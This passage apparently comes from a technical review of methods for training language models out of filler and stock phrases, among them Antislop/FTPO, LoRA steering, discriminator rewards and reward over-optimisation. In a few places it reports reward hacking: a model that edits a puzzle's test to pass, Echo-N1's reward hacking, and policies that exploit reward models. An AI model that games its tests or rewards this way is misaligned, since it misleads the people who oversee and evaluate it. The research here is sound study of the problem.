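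A very high ratio reflects how rare a pattern is in human writing more than how often a reader meets it. The single-word ratios also depend on genre, because Paech and colleagues compare single words with wordfreq, a collection of word frequencies in general English, but compare sequences of words with human fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg. "Muttered", "grinned" and "nodded" all appear on most models' lists, and novelists use these words much more than journalists do. So part of the measured overuse is probably a difference between fiction and other text, and a developer who trains against the list may push some words below the human rate for fiction.

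With the published settings, a list of 2,000 patterns contains the 1,000 most overused words, 500 word pairs and 500 word triples. The developer can read the list and exempt entries before using it.

### Going back to the first word

The most direct way to stop a model from writing a phrase is to block its first token, but this does a lot of damage. If the tokens of "catatonic" are "cat" and "atonic", blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

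The Antislop sampler, the project's program for generating text, waits until the whole pattern has appeared. It then returns to the position where the pattern began, reduces the probability of the token it had chosen there, and samples again. The new probability is

old probability × 10^(−10s),

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. Before sampling, a filter removes any token whose probability is too small a fraction of the leading token's. If the same token wins again, the sampler lets the pattern stand.

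Paech and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, when "tapestry" is on the list and s is 0.2. The model begins "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The sampler reduces 0.99 to 0.0099, but "Mural" still has only about a twentieth of that probability. The filter's threshold is a tenth, so it removes "Mural" and "Tapestry" stays. In a less constrained sentence, several other words would pass the filter and one of them would probably replace the listed word. The sampler therefore roughly tests whether the context requires the word, which a fixed penalty in the reward does not do. In one experiment, a strength of 0.4 removed about 90% of listed patterns from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them.

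The sampler can also search for sentence patterns. With rules for "not X, but Y" and similar patterns, it reduced the number of matches in a small Qwen model's output to zero, although the same rules both blocked and counted the patterns. The main drawback is that the sampler discards text and tries again whenever it finds a match, which cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns on the list and by 96% with 8,000.

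### Training on a single token

To avoid that overhead, Paech and colleagues use the sampler to produce training data, then train the model to avoid the patterns on its own. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the token that would have begun the listed pattern, and the alternatives that passed the filter. In their example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

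This avoids two weaknesses of a penalty in reinforcement learning. First, a model that names its princess Elara in 99% of stories rarely produces a rollout without the name for comparison, but the sampler can construct an alternative wherever the model has a plausible second choice. Second, a penalty on a whole rollout lowers the probability of every token in the story along with the name, whereas here the training signal falls on the one token where the pattern starts.

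The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. If one token's logit is 2 above another's, it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Write Δ for a chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's. The first part of the loss is a weighted average, over the chosen tokens, of

log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), with weight (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1.

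Here m is the lead that the chosen token should reach, by default 2. Suppose the logit for "Elara" starts 3 above the logit for "Freya", so Δ is −3. The weight is 1 and the loss is about 5, which pushes the logits to close the gap and then reverse it. When "Freya" leads by 1, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 1.3. When it leads by 2, the weight is zero and this pair stops affecting the model. DPO has no such cutoff and keeps widening the gap, though more and more slowly.

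Two further terms hold the model near its starting point:

total loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average squared movement of the chosen and rejected logits, beyond a free zone) + λ₂ × (average squared movement of all other logits).

The penalty applies to changes in logits because a KL penalty would also push down the logits of unrelated tokens. If training cuts the probability of "Elara" from 80% to 5%, the other 75 percentage points must go to other tokens, including thousands that are in neither list. A KL penalty would count these increases as a departure from the starting model. The squared difference for an unrelated token stays at zero as long as its own logit does not change.

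### What FTPO removed, and at what cost

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with FTPO and with DPO on the same preference pairs. GPT-5 graded 1,000 short stories from each version of the model on a 100-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. The lexical variety score combines several measures of how many different words and phrases a text contains, scaled so that the untrained model scores 100.

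| Version (patterns on the list) | Listed patterns removed | Quality, short stories | Quality, long stories | Lexical variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO (2,000) | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO (4,000) | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO (8,000) | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO (2,000) | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO (4,000) | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO (8,000) | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

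FTPO removed more of the patterns than DPO and left short-story scores almost unchanged, while DPO lowered them by 5 to 13 points. The difference was larger in long stories, where a damaged model is more likely to become repetitive. DPO also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 88.8% to between 84.7% and 86.4%, compared with at least 87.6% for FTPO. Blocking first tokens gave the worst results, with a quality score of 28 at 8,000 patterns. The sampler alone removed everything on the list and scored slightly above the untrained model.

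The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO because developers normally use it on whole responses, and here it trained on single tokens with β at 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising β to 1 reduced the quality loss to less than 1%, but DPO then removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

Changing FTPO's safeguards involves the same trade-off. In one test with default settings, FTPO removed 84.5% of the patterns at a quality score of 67.9. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cutoff, removal rose to 98.2%, but quality fell to 19.6 as the model began repeating single words. Making the penalty on the chosen and rejected logits eight times as strong gave the best quality, 69.7, but removed only 55.9%. FTPO also removed 89% of a 1,000-pattern list from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama model was prone to damage, so Paech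 and colleagues trained only its output layer.

Removing nine tenths of the listed patterns changed the quality of short stories by about one point in either direction. The judge, GPT-5, was given one story at a time, and its criteria mostly covered damage such as spelling and formatting errors, incoherence and repetition. Someone who read many stories might well notice an improvement that this test can't detect, but no people rated the texts. The experiments also covered only fiction, and the list contained tics such as "voice barely above a whisper", so a story could lose them all and still have too many paragraphs.

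### Rewriting the corrective contrast

The Antislop data replace one token at a time, which suits names and stock phrases, but removing a corrective contrast often requires rewriting the sentence. Boggia therefore collected pairs of Italian texts in which one version used the contrast for emphasis and the other expressed the same content plainly. An English equivalent would pair "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" with "I work as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change".

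Boggia trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and learns a small set of additions to them, called an adapter. The first pilot used DPO on 570 pairs. The model learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but on new prompts the rate of corrective contrasts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. The second pilot used SFT to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the plain versions from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7.

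A known weakness of DPO could explain the first result. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the starting model. If the log-probability of the plain version falls by 2 and that of the emphatic version falls by 5, the loss improves even though the plain version has become less likely. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may contain just as many contrasts. SFT can't fail this way because it directly raises the probability of the plain text.

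The pilots differed in more than the training method, so they don't establish that SFT is better in general. The second pilot also had 40% more pairs, filtered them for similar meaning, and used an adapter with twice the rank, which gives it more capacity. The apparent rise under DPO may be noise. Boggia's figures for the model before training range from about 60 to 75 across evaluations with different prompts, so a change of 8.6 is not large. It is safer to conclude that this DPO run failed to reduce the habit.

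SFT overshot, since Boggia puts the human rate at about 12 per 10,000 words in Italian argument and 14 in oratory. An adapter allows a correction after training, because the developer can add only a fraction α of it to the model:

weights = original weights + α × adapter.

Boggia tried five values of α on six prompts, with six responses to each.

| α | Oratory | Promotional text | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
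| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

At α = 0.75, argument reached 12.3, almost exactly the human figure. Oratory had already fallen to zero by then and would have needed an α between 0.25 and 0.5. A single value of α therefore has the same limitation as a single penalty λ, but α is easier to adjust because the developer can change it for each genre without retraining.

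The numbers are too rough to identify a precise setting. Each cell is based on 12 responses. If these averaged 300 words, a rate of 12.3 means four or five contrasts in total, and the jump to 96.0 in promotional text could be partly chance. The human rate for argument is based on one author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, and was measured with the Italian detector, which has a precision of 0.17 on human text. If the detector is equally imprecise on Beccaria, his true rate is about 2, and the best setting is closer to full strength.

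Boggia did not measure whether the trained model kept its meaning. He read some outputs and found them coherent, but a model that has learned to avoid rejecting things might also stop correcting users' mistakes. Two other methods reduced contrasts without training an adapter. A one-line instruction to avoid them cut their rate in Claude models' Italian from 56.9 to 17.2 in argument and from 39.6 to 10.9 in oratory. Generating six responses and keeping the one with the fewest contrasts cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9.

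### A small model trained on filtered answers

Selection of this kind can also supply training data. Kannike (2026), in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, describes an unreviewed experiment he ran on a laptop. He wrote a detector that computes a weighted count, per 1,000 words, of habits such as em dashes, corrective contrasts, lists of three and words like "delve". Human writing usually scores below 15 by his account, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 121.

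Kannike used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. The teacher was the original model with temporary help. In the first round, that help was an instruction to write plainly and a change to the model's internal activations. The teacher answered 288 prompts, and a filter kept the answers that scored low and passed checks for broken text. The student, an adapter on the original model, learned to give those answers without the instruction. This brought the score down to about 20.

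In the second round, the first student became the teacher, again with the plain-style instruction and with an edit to four neurons that reduced corrective contrasts. The new student trained on the 171 best answers and scored 9.9. Its writing was worse. An opinion piece about a company's new software took no position, a personal blog post became a story about someone else's family, and an article on houseplants cited a university study that does not exist. The student also joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original model, a habit the detector didn't count. Kannike traced it to his own instruction, which had told the teacher to link sentences with "because, so, but, which", and two rounds of imitation had turned that advice into overuse.

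He then wrote checks for whether an answer does what the prompt asks. For example, an opinion piece must state its position early, an email must have a greeting, and the length must roughly match the request. He also checked for invented studies and for the new way of joining sentences. The second student did what the prompt asked in only 60% of its answers, compared with 78% for the original model. For the third round, the teacher wrote three answers to each prompt under a new instruction that put the task first. Only about 30% of these answers passed every check and scored below 12, and they covered 161 prompts.

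The student trained on these answers, which Kannike released, scored 12.5 on 40 prompts it had not seen. It did what the prompt asked 80% of the time and almost stopped inventing studies. The rate of the ", which" and ", so" joins fell from 1.4 to 0.3 per 100 words. The student also answered all 30 questions in a factual quiz correctly, as the original had. The gains on the new checks are partly to be expected, because the training answers were selected using the same checks.

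Unlike a penalty, the filter treats an answer scoring 11 the same as one scoring 0, so the filter itself doesn't require a complete ban. Even so, em dashes fell from 20.5 per 1,000 words to none. Kannike describes the released model's voice as flat, with runs of short declarative sentences. The model still invents people and places, such as a coffee shop on Maple Street run by a woman named Maria, and it often writes nearly 200 words when asked for 150.

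No readers have compared the versions in a blind test, and the detector's scores for the last two are hardly different. The released model scored 10.2 in one technical form and 12.5 in another, a difference Kannike attributes to sampling alone. It is almost as large as the gap between the released model and the version that invented studies.

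## Learned scores of writing quality

The penalties and filters described so far work only on patterns that someone has already named. Some faults are hard to list, such as a paragraph that never makes a point. A model can instead learn to score writing from examples of better and worse text. Researchers have taken these examples from expert editors, readers' votes, judges that apply written criteria, and ordinary human text.

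### Expert edits

An editor who cuts a phrase records a judgement without having to explain it. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained scorers on 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and edited by experienced writers. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, with about eight edits each. In one, the editor kept "The rain intensified" and deleted the rest of the sentence, "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". Together, the edits to that paragraph raised its score from 3.3 to 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10.

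The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, and both may be poor. A draft and its edited version share most of their words, so most of the differences are changes an editor thought worth making.

Chakrabarty and colleagues built the best scorer from ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They trained it on 1,000 of the pairs to identify the edited version and predict each paragraph's score. They then tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five sources, alongside prompted language models and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. The table gives the percentage of comparisons where each chose the better text, which would be 50% for guessing.

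| Texts compared (basis for the right answer) | Edit-trained scorer | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors and machine imitations (authorship) | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100 |
| *New Yorker* stories and machine stories (experts) | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Machine drafts and edited versions (experts) | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them (authorship) | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
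| Chatbots' creative writing (public votes) | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

GPT-4o preferred the machine's imitation to the award-winning author's own paragraph more than nine times out of ten. Using it as the judge in training would have rewarded the prose that the editors were correcting. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

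The edit-trained scorer leads o3 by ten points on average, but it beat o3 on only two of the five sources. One of those two counts the human author as the winner by default, without anyone having compared the texts. The other comes from the same collection as the scorer's training data. o3 did as well or better on the remaining three. The scorer is therefore good at recognising improvements to machine prose, which is what a developer trying to reduce filler needs, but there is less evidence that it recognises good writing in general.

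Low scores partly reflect a lack of content. To study this, the team added 180 published paragraphs to the scorer's training data, retrained it, and had several models write from short and long prompts. With about 30 words of content, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With 150 to 200 words, the more recent models reached about 7.0, while creative writing students reached 8.6 from the same detailed content. A model that has to write a paragraph from one sentence of content will probably pad it, and rewarding style can't supply the missing material.

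### Selecting with a score and training on it

The researchers used their scorer to choose among revisions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak phrases in a draft and replace them. They then produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts and discarded any revision that scored below its draft. Without knowing the scores, nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text: the draft, a random surviving revision and the highest-scoring revision.

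The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random revision and 1.58 for the top-scoring revision. Revising alone helped a little, and choosing by score helped much more. Across all pairs, the writers agreed with the scorer 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

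This is good evidence that the score works for selecting finished text, but no model in this experiment was trained on it. Picking the best of 20 revisions can make any particular revision at most 20 times as likely as before, because it must first appear among 20 ordinary samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the relative odds of a response by e^10, or about 22,000, for each extra point of reward. Training can therefore make common what the original model would almost never have written, and the writers' rankings don't show how accurate the score is on such text.

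### Readers' choices

Votes are more plentiful than expert edits, which are expensive. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes in each pair counts as better.

Raw upvotes are a poor measure of quality, partly because a story posted early has longer to collect them. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser. They also required each story to have at least ten upvotes and the two totals to differ clearly. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

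Filtering the pairs helped more than adding more of them. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% agreement with readers. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without balancing for length, reached 70% and scored the longer story much higher in most pairs.

With the filtered data, the best trained models agreed with readers on 78% of the test pairs. These included a Bradley-Terry reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a model that answers "A" or "B". The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and small open models reached 56% to 66%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered agreement to 72%.

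People wrote all of those stories, but a reward model used in training has to score stories written by machines. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They took the stories that their reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt and asked 46 crowd workers which was better. The workers chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This is only slightly better than chance, even though each pair had the widest score gap among the 64 stories, but Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the model generalises. Stories by the same two models may be hard to tell apart, in which case the workers would also disagree with each other.

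The votes also reward things that have little to do with filler, so a padded story with a clever ending could do well. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while losing ones felt dry or were hard to follow. A separate analysis linked winning to detailed descriptions of a protagonist's inner thoughts, and losing to long passages explaining an invented world.

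Readers' votes and expert edits do not seem to measure the same quality. On the comparisons of machine drafts with edited versions, the edit-trained scorer reached 72.6% and the LitBench model 47.8%. The LitBench model also scored about 50% at telling award-winning authors from machine imitations, but 66.8% at telling those authors from students, almost the same as the edit-trained scorer. Neither model did much better than chance at predicting public votes on chatbots' writing. A developer has to decide whose preferences a score should represent before training on it.

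### Judges that apply written criteria

A reward model that outputs one number gives no reason for it. Several teams instead train a language model to write a critique before giving a verdict, hoping that criteria stated in words will be harder to satisfy with empty text. The LitBench result for written reasoning suggests that writing a critique first can make a judge less accurate. *Writing-Zero* found something similar, but training with its less accurate judge produced a better writing model.

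*Writing-Zero*, from Alibaba, trains a judge model to compare two responses to the same request. The judge uses general principles of good writing to draft more specific ones for that request, then criticises both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. The team first trained it to imitate about 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that favoured the response known to be preferred, regardless of which response came first. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge when it scored the preferred response higher and penalising it when it scored that response lower.

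Turning such comparisons into a reward for the policy requires a reference response. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. Every other response gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise. If the reference happens to be unusually good or bad, nearly all the rewards are the same, so the algorithm skips any group whose rewards are too lopsided (in a group of 16, a total above 9 or below −9). Because the reference always comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves.

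On a test set of Chinese creative writing, the judge agreed with people on 57.5% of pairs, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on more data. The ranking reversed when the team trained the same base model against each. A separate reward model, which the team had found to agree well with people, scored the policy trained with the judge at 3.84 and the one trained with the ordinary reward model at 2.83. The lower-scoring policy had begun to produce gibberish. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a policy trained against it will write.

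The self-justification described in the previous section made up 4.5% of the average response after training with the judge, compared with about 22% after training with the ordinary reward model. However, the two policies were trained with different algorithms as well as different rewards, so either or both could explain the reduction.

People compared the models' responses to 166 requests. Training a fine-tuned model with the judge made its response better in 47 cases, worse in 13 and equally good in 106. Compared with training the same fine-tuned model with the ordinary reward model, training with the judge produced a better response in 28 cases, a worse one in 18 and an equally good one in 120, a difference that could easily be chance.

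Professional screenwriters supplied the preferences for a similar judge of stories. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected over 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each with a screenwriter's choice but no explanation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the missing analysis and kept it only when Gemini's choice matched the screenwriter's in both orders of presentation. Only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed this test. They used the rest for reinforcement learning, along with new pairs on which several strong models all made the same choice. A confident wrong verdict counted three times as much as a confident right one, to concentrate the training on the judge's mistakes.

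The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. Li and colleagues then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model, and report that the model's stories beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's in overall quality. The training pairs on which models all agreed are a possible weakness, since models can share a bias toward machine prose, as GPT-4o's choices above suggest.

Few of these criteria mention filler. The storytelling judge scores stories on coherence, originality, emotional engagement, consistent characters and whether they follow their outlines. A story could meet all of these criteria and still be twice as long as necessary. The Kimi K2 rubrics described in the previous section are an exception, but their rule against opening praise covers only one kind of padding, and a judge still has to decide whether a sentence in the middle of a response tells the reader anything.

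### Learning to pass for human

It is also possible to train without asking anyone which text is better. A discriminator is a model that learns to tell human text from the policy's text, and its estimate that a text is human can serve as a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine this with a check that the response does its job:

reward = (1 if the response passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(response).

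D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the response. The reward is the product of the two parts, so a response that fails gets zero however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, on human examples and on the policy's recent and earlier responses.

For a perfect discriminator that sees equal numbers of human and machine texts,

D = h / (h + m),

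where h is how often people write a text with given features and m is how often the policy does. Suppose people use a phrase in 5% of their responses, and the discriminator looks only at whether the phrase is present. Its scores then depend on how often the policy currently uses the phrase:

| Policy's rate | Score with the phrase | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
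| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Leaving the phrase out gets a higher reward when the policy overuses it, and including it gets a higher reward when the policy uses it too little. At the human rate, both choices get the same reward, so there is no further push in either direction. No fixed set of scores could do this, as the second section showed. If the discriminator stopped learning at the first row, it would drive the policy's use of the phrase towards zero.

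In practice, training can be unstable because the discriminator is imperfect and both models change at once. Damani and colleagues paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on new responses reached 80%, to stop it from getting too far ahead of the policy. They also found that a discriminator reading whole stories relied heavily on length, which made the policy's stories swing between long and short. They instead gave the discriminator a short description of each story, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and covering plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. The description contains some information about filler, such as whether the prose is concise or repetitive and whether the story is clichéd. But it leaves out most of the wording, so the discriminator can't bring a tic such as "Elara" down to the human rate.

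In the first of three tests of the method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired faulty Python programs, with 22,000 human repairs as examples. Its success rate rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the check alone. The model trained on the check alone often rewrote the whole program, although its prompt told it not to. With the discriminator, the model made small repairs like those people make.

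The second task was a number puzzle with a flaw that let the model pass by editing the test. Training on the check alone made the model cheat more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles the model solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%. For this task, the discriminator's examples came from another language model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them contained the same trick, so it had learned what was typical of those examples rather than of people.

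The third task, story writing, has no objective check, so the researchers instead used whether a judge preferred the model's story to a human one. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 popular stories from the same Reddit forum that LitBench uses, then trained it with and without the discriminator. GPT-5.5 judged the final comparisons, using a different prompt from the training judge's. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% with the discriminator, and to slightly more without it.

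Without the discriminator, the model converged on a narrow style that the judge preferred. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The training judge's instructions may have contributed, since they said not to prefer a story merely because it was shorter. Adding the discriminator removed most of this excess but slightly lowered the win rate. GPT-5.5 chose the winners and labelled the tone and style, and no people rated the stories.

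A discriminator can also use a few features that a developer can inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes each response by eight numbers, including its length, its topics and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products. The square of the length allows the reward to peak at a typical human length. Without it, a reward based on length alone could only keep rising or keep falling as responses get longer.

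### Whether human-like writing is good writing

The case for resemblance to human writing is simplest for tics, because a policy that matched human writing in every respect would have none, including those that nobody has noticed yet. Resemblance also predicts quality fairly well when one text is human and the other is not. Pangram, which learned only to detect machine text, averaged 65.0% on the writing benchmark, slightly above o3. In the story experiment, the discriminator removed overwriting that would have bothered many readers, though no one had listed it as a fault.

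Pangram's success, however, came almost entirely from comparisons between people and machines. It scored 47.3% when both texts were by people, because a detector isn't designed to rank an award-winning author above a student. A policy rewarded for resembling human writing would also learn its padding, muddle and clichés. Some differences from human writing are improvements, but if people misspell one word in a hundred, a discriminator given the raw text will reward a model for doing the same.

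One version in the story experiment was trained on the discriminator alone, which comes closest to separating the two qualities. Its stories stayed close to human ones in tone, genre and similar features, but its win rate barely improved. In the programming task, the same kind of training taught the model to make small repairs, but the repairs were not correct more often. The resemblance was only in broad features, so closer imitation might have helped more. Still, these results suggest that resemblance works best as a restraint on another reward. Resemblance can also fail as the only reward. *Echo-N1* (2025) rewarded a chatbot whenever a judge mistook its reply for a person's, and it reports severe reward hacking.

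The choice of human examples matters as much as the method. Damani and colleagues kept only Reddit stories that readers had scored highly. When Chakrabarty and colleagues added published paragraphs to their training data, they scored every paragraph by an award-winning author 10 and every paragraph by a published student 7.5, regardless of its quality. In both cases, people had decided what counted as good writing before the model was trained. For reducing filler, the most useful examples are probably texts that a careful editor has already trimmed.

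## When the score rises and the writing gets worse

Every score in the previous section matched people's judgments to some extent on existing texts, but training favours whichever new texts score highest, including those that don't deserve their scores.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows during training. Having people rate every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and tracked the policies' scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

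Both scores rose at first. Then the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and count the starting model's gold score as zero. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) In words, moving away from the starting model improves the responses at a rate set by α, but a deduction for the proxy's errors grows with distance and eventually outweighs the gain.

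Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and a policy at d = 7.4 scores no better than the starting model. The formula fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

A fall in quality as the score rises suggests that the reward model makes errors the policy can learn to exploit, such as overrating a phrase that fits into any response. Random errors would not normally cause a fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, quality would still rise by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score.

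Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. A larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model as a smaller one's. Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

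*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula for the curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, a question the original study left open.

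### Penalties that change during training

The curve shows that quality falls, but not what the worse writing looks like. Baldo and colleagues recorded both in training runs on creative writing and clinical counselling. In each run, they trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that was already post-trained, for 200 steps. For creative writing, the model wrote stories for the LitBench prompts, and the LitBench reward model scored them. For counselling, it wrote the next reply to a patient, and a private reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the reply.

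An external benchmark estimated true quality in each task. For stories, this was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria for a score from 0 to 100. For counselling, it was MindEval, in which the policy talks with 50 simulated patients and a language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

For each task, the researchers compared training on the reward model alone with a method they call Dynalize, which adds penalties as training goes on:

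1. Every five steps, a large language model (the proposer) reads 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores. It looks for faults in rollouts that scored above their group's average, since the reward model already discourages the rest.
2. The proposer writes each fault as a rule that a judge can check on a single response. A rule needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing rule covers the same fault.
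3. At most one new rule per round joins the penalty buffer, the list of rules currently in force. A rule leaves the buffer when no sampled rollout breaks it.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every rollout against the whole buffer.

The reward is then

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of rules the response breaks.

A response loses half a point for breaking a rule, however many times it breaks it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a half-point lead wins 62% of comparisons, so a response that breaks a rule can still come out ahead if the reward model scores it clearly higher. An earlier system, DR Tulu, used a similar idea. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it kept adding negative rules to its rubrics as exploits emerged in training.

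| Training | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising in both tasks while the benchmark score fell from its peak. Over the last 50 steps, stories from the run without the penalty scored 1.26 points higher on the reward model than stories from the run with it, which corresponds to winning 78% of comparisons. But the run without the penalty scored almost five points lower on the benchmark.

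The penalties also raised the peak scores, so they did more than postpone the decline. The story score still fell by 1.6 points from its best checkpoint, compared with 4.1 without penalties. Part of any such fall is due to chance, because the highest of several noisy measurements usually overstates the true score.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

During training on the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the opening spread in the same way until a rule explicitly covered it, and then declined. In the stories, the unpenalised policy settled on one theme whatever the prompt, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", though neither this word nor "Okay" is a fault in a single response.

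The proposer found 20 faults in counselling and 15 in stories, many of them filler. The counselling rules covered restating the patient's words for three or more sentences before asking a question, and explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked. The story rules covered epilogues that repeat the theme after the plot has ended. Over 90% of the unpenalised counselling replies broke at least one rule, and the average reply broke more than four. With penalties, the average was below two, though the most common habits still appeared at low rates.

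One patient told the counsellor that irritation "kinda took over". The unpenalised policy generated a reply that opened with "Okay", recapped the patient's week, mentioned a family brunch, suggested three exercises and asked which would feel workable. The penalised policy generated three short sentences asking what had happened when the irritation took over.

About half of the total fall across MindEval's five criteria came from the one that covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. That rating fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell by only 0.12.

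Habits also spread through the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, although the reward model never scored that reasoning. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The update applies a story's advantage to its reasoning as well, so it can reinforce phrases in the reasoning that merely accompany high-scoring stories. Baldo and colleagues add that the reasoning shapes the answer, so habits may transfer between the two.

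The researchers tested whether the reward model would detect the repetition if given several replies in a row. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model received the conversation so far each time. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the proposer again found stacked questions and menus of options.

### Retraining the reward model

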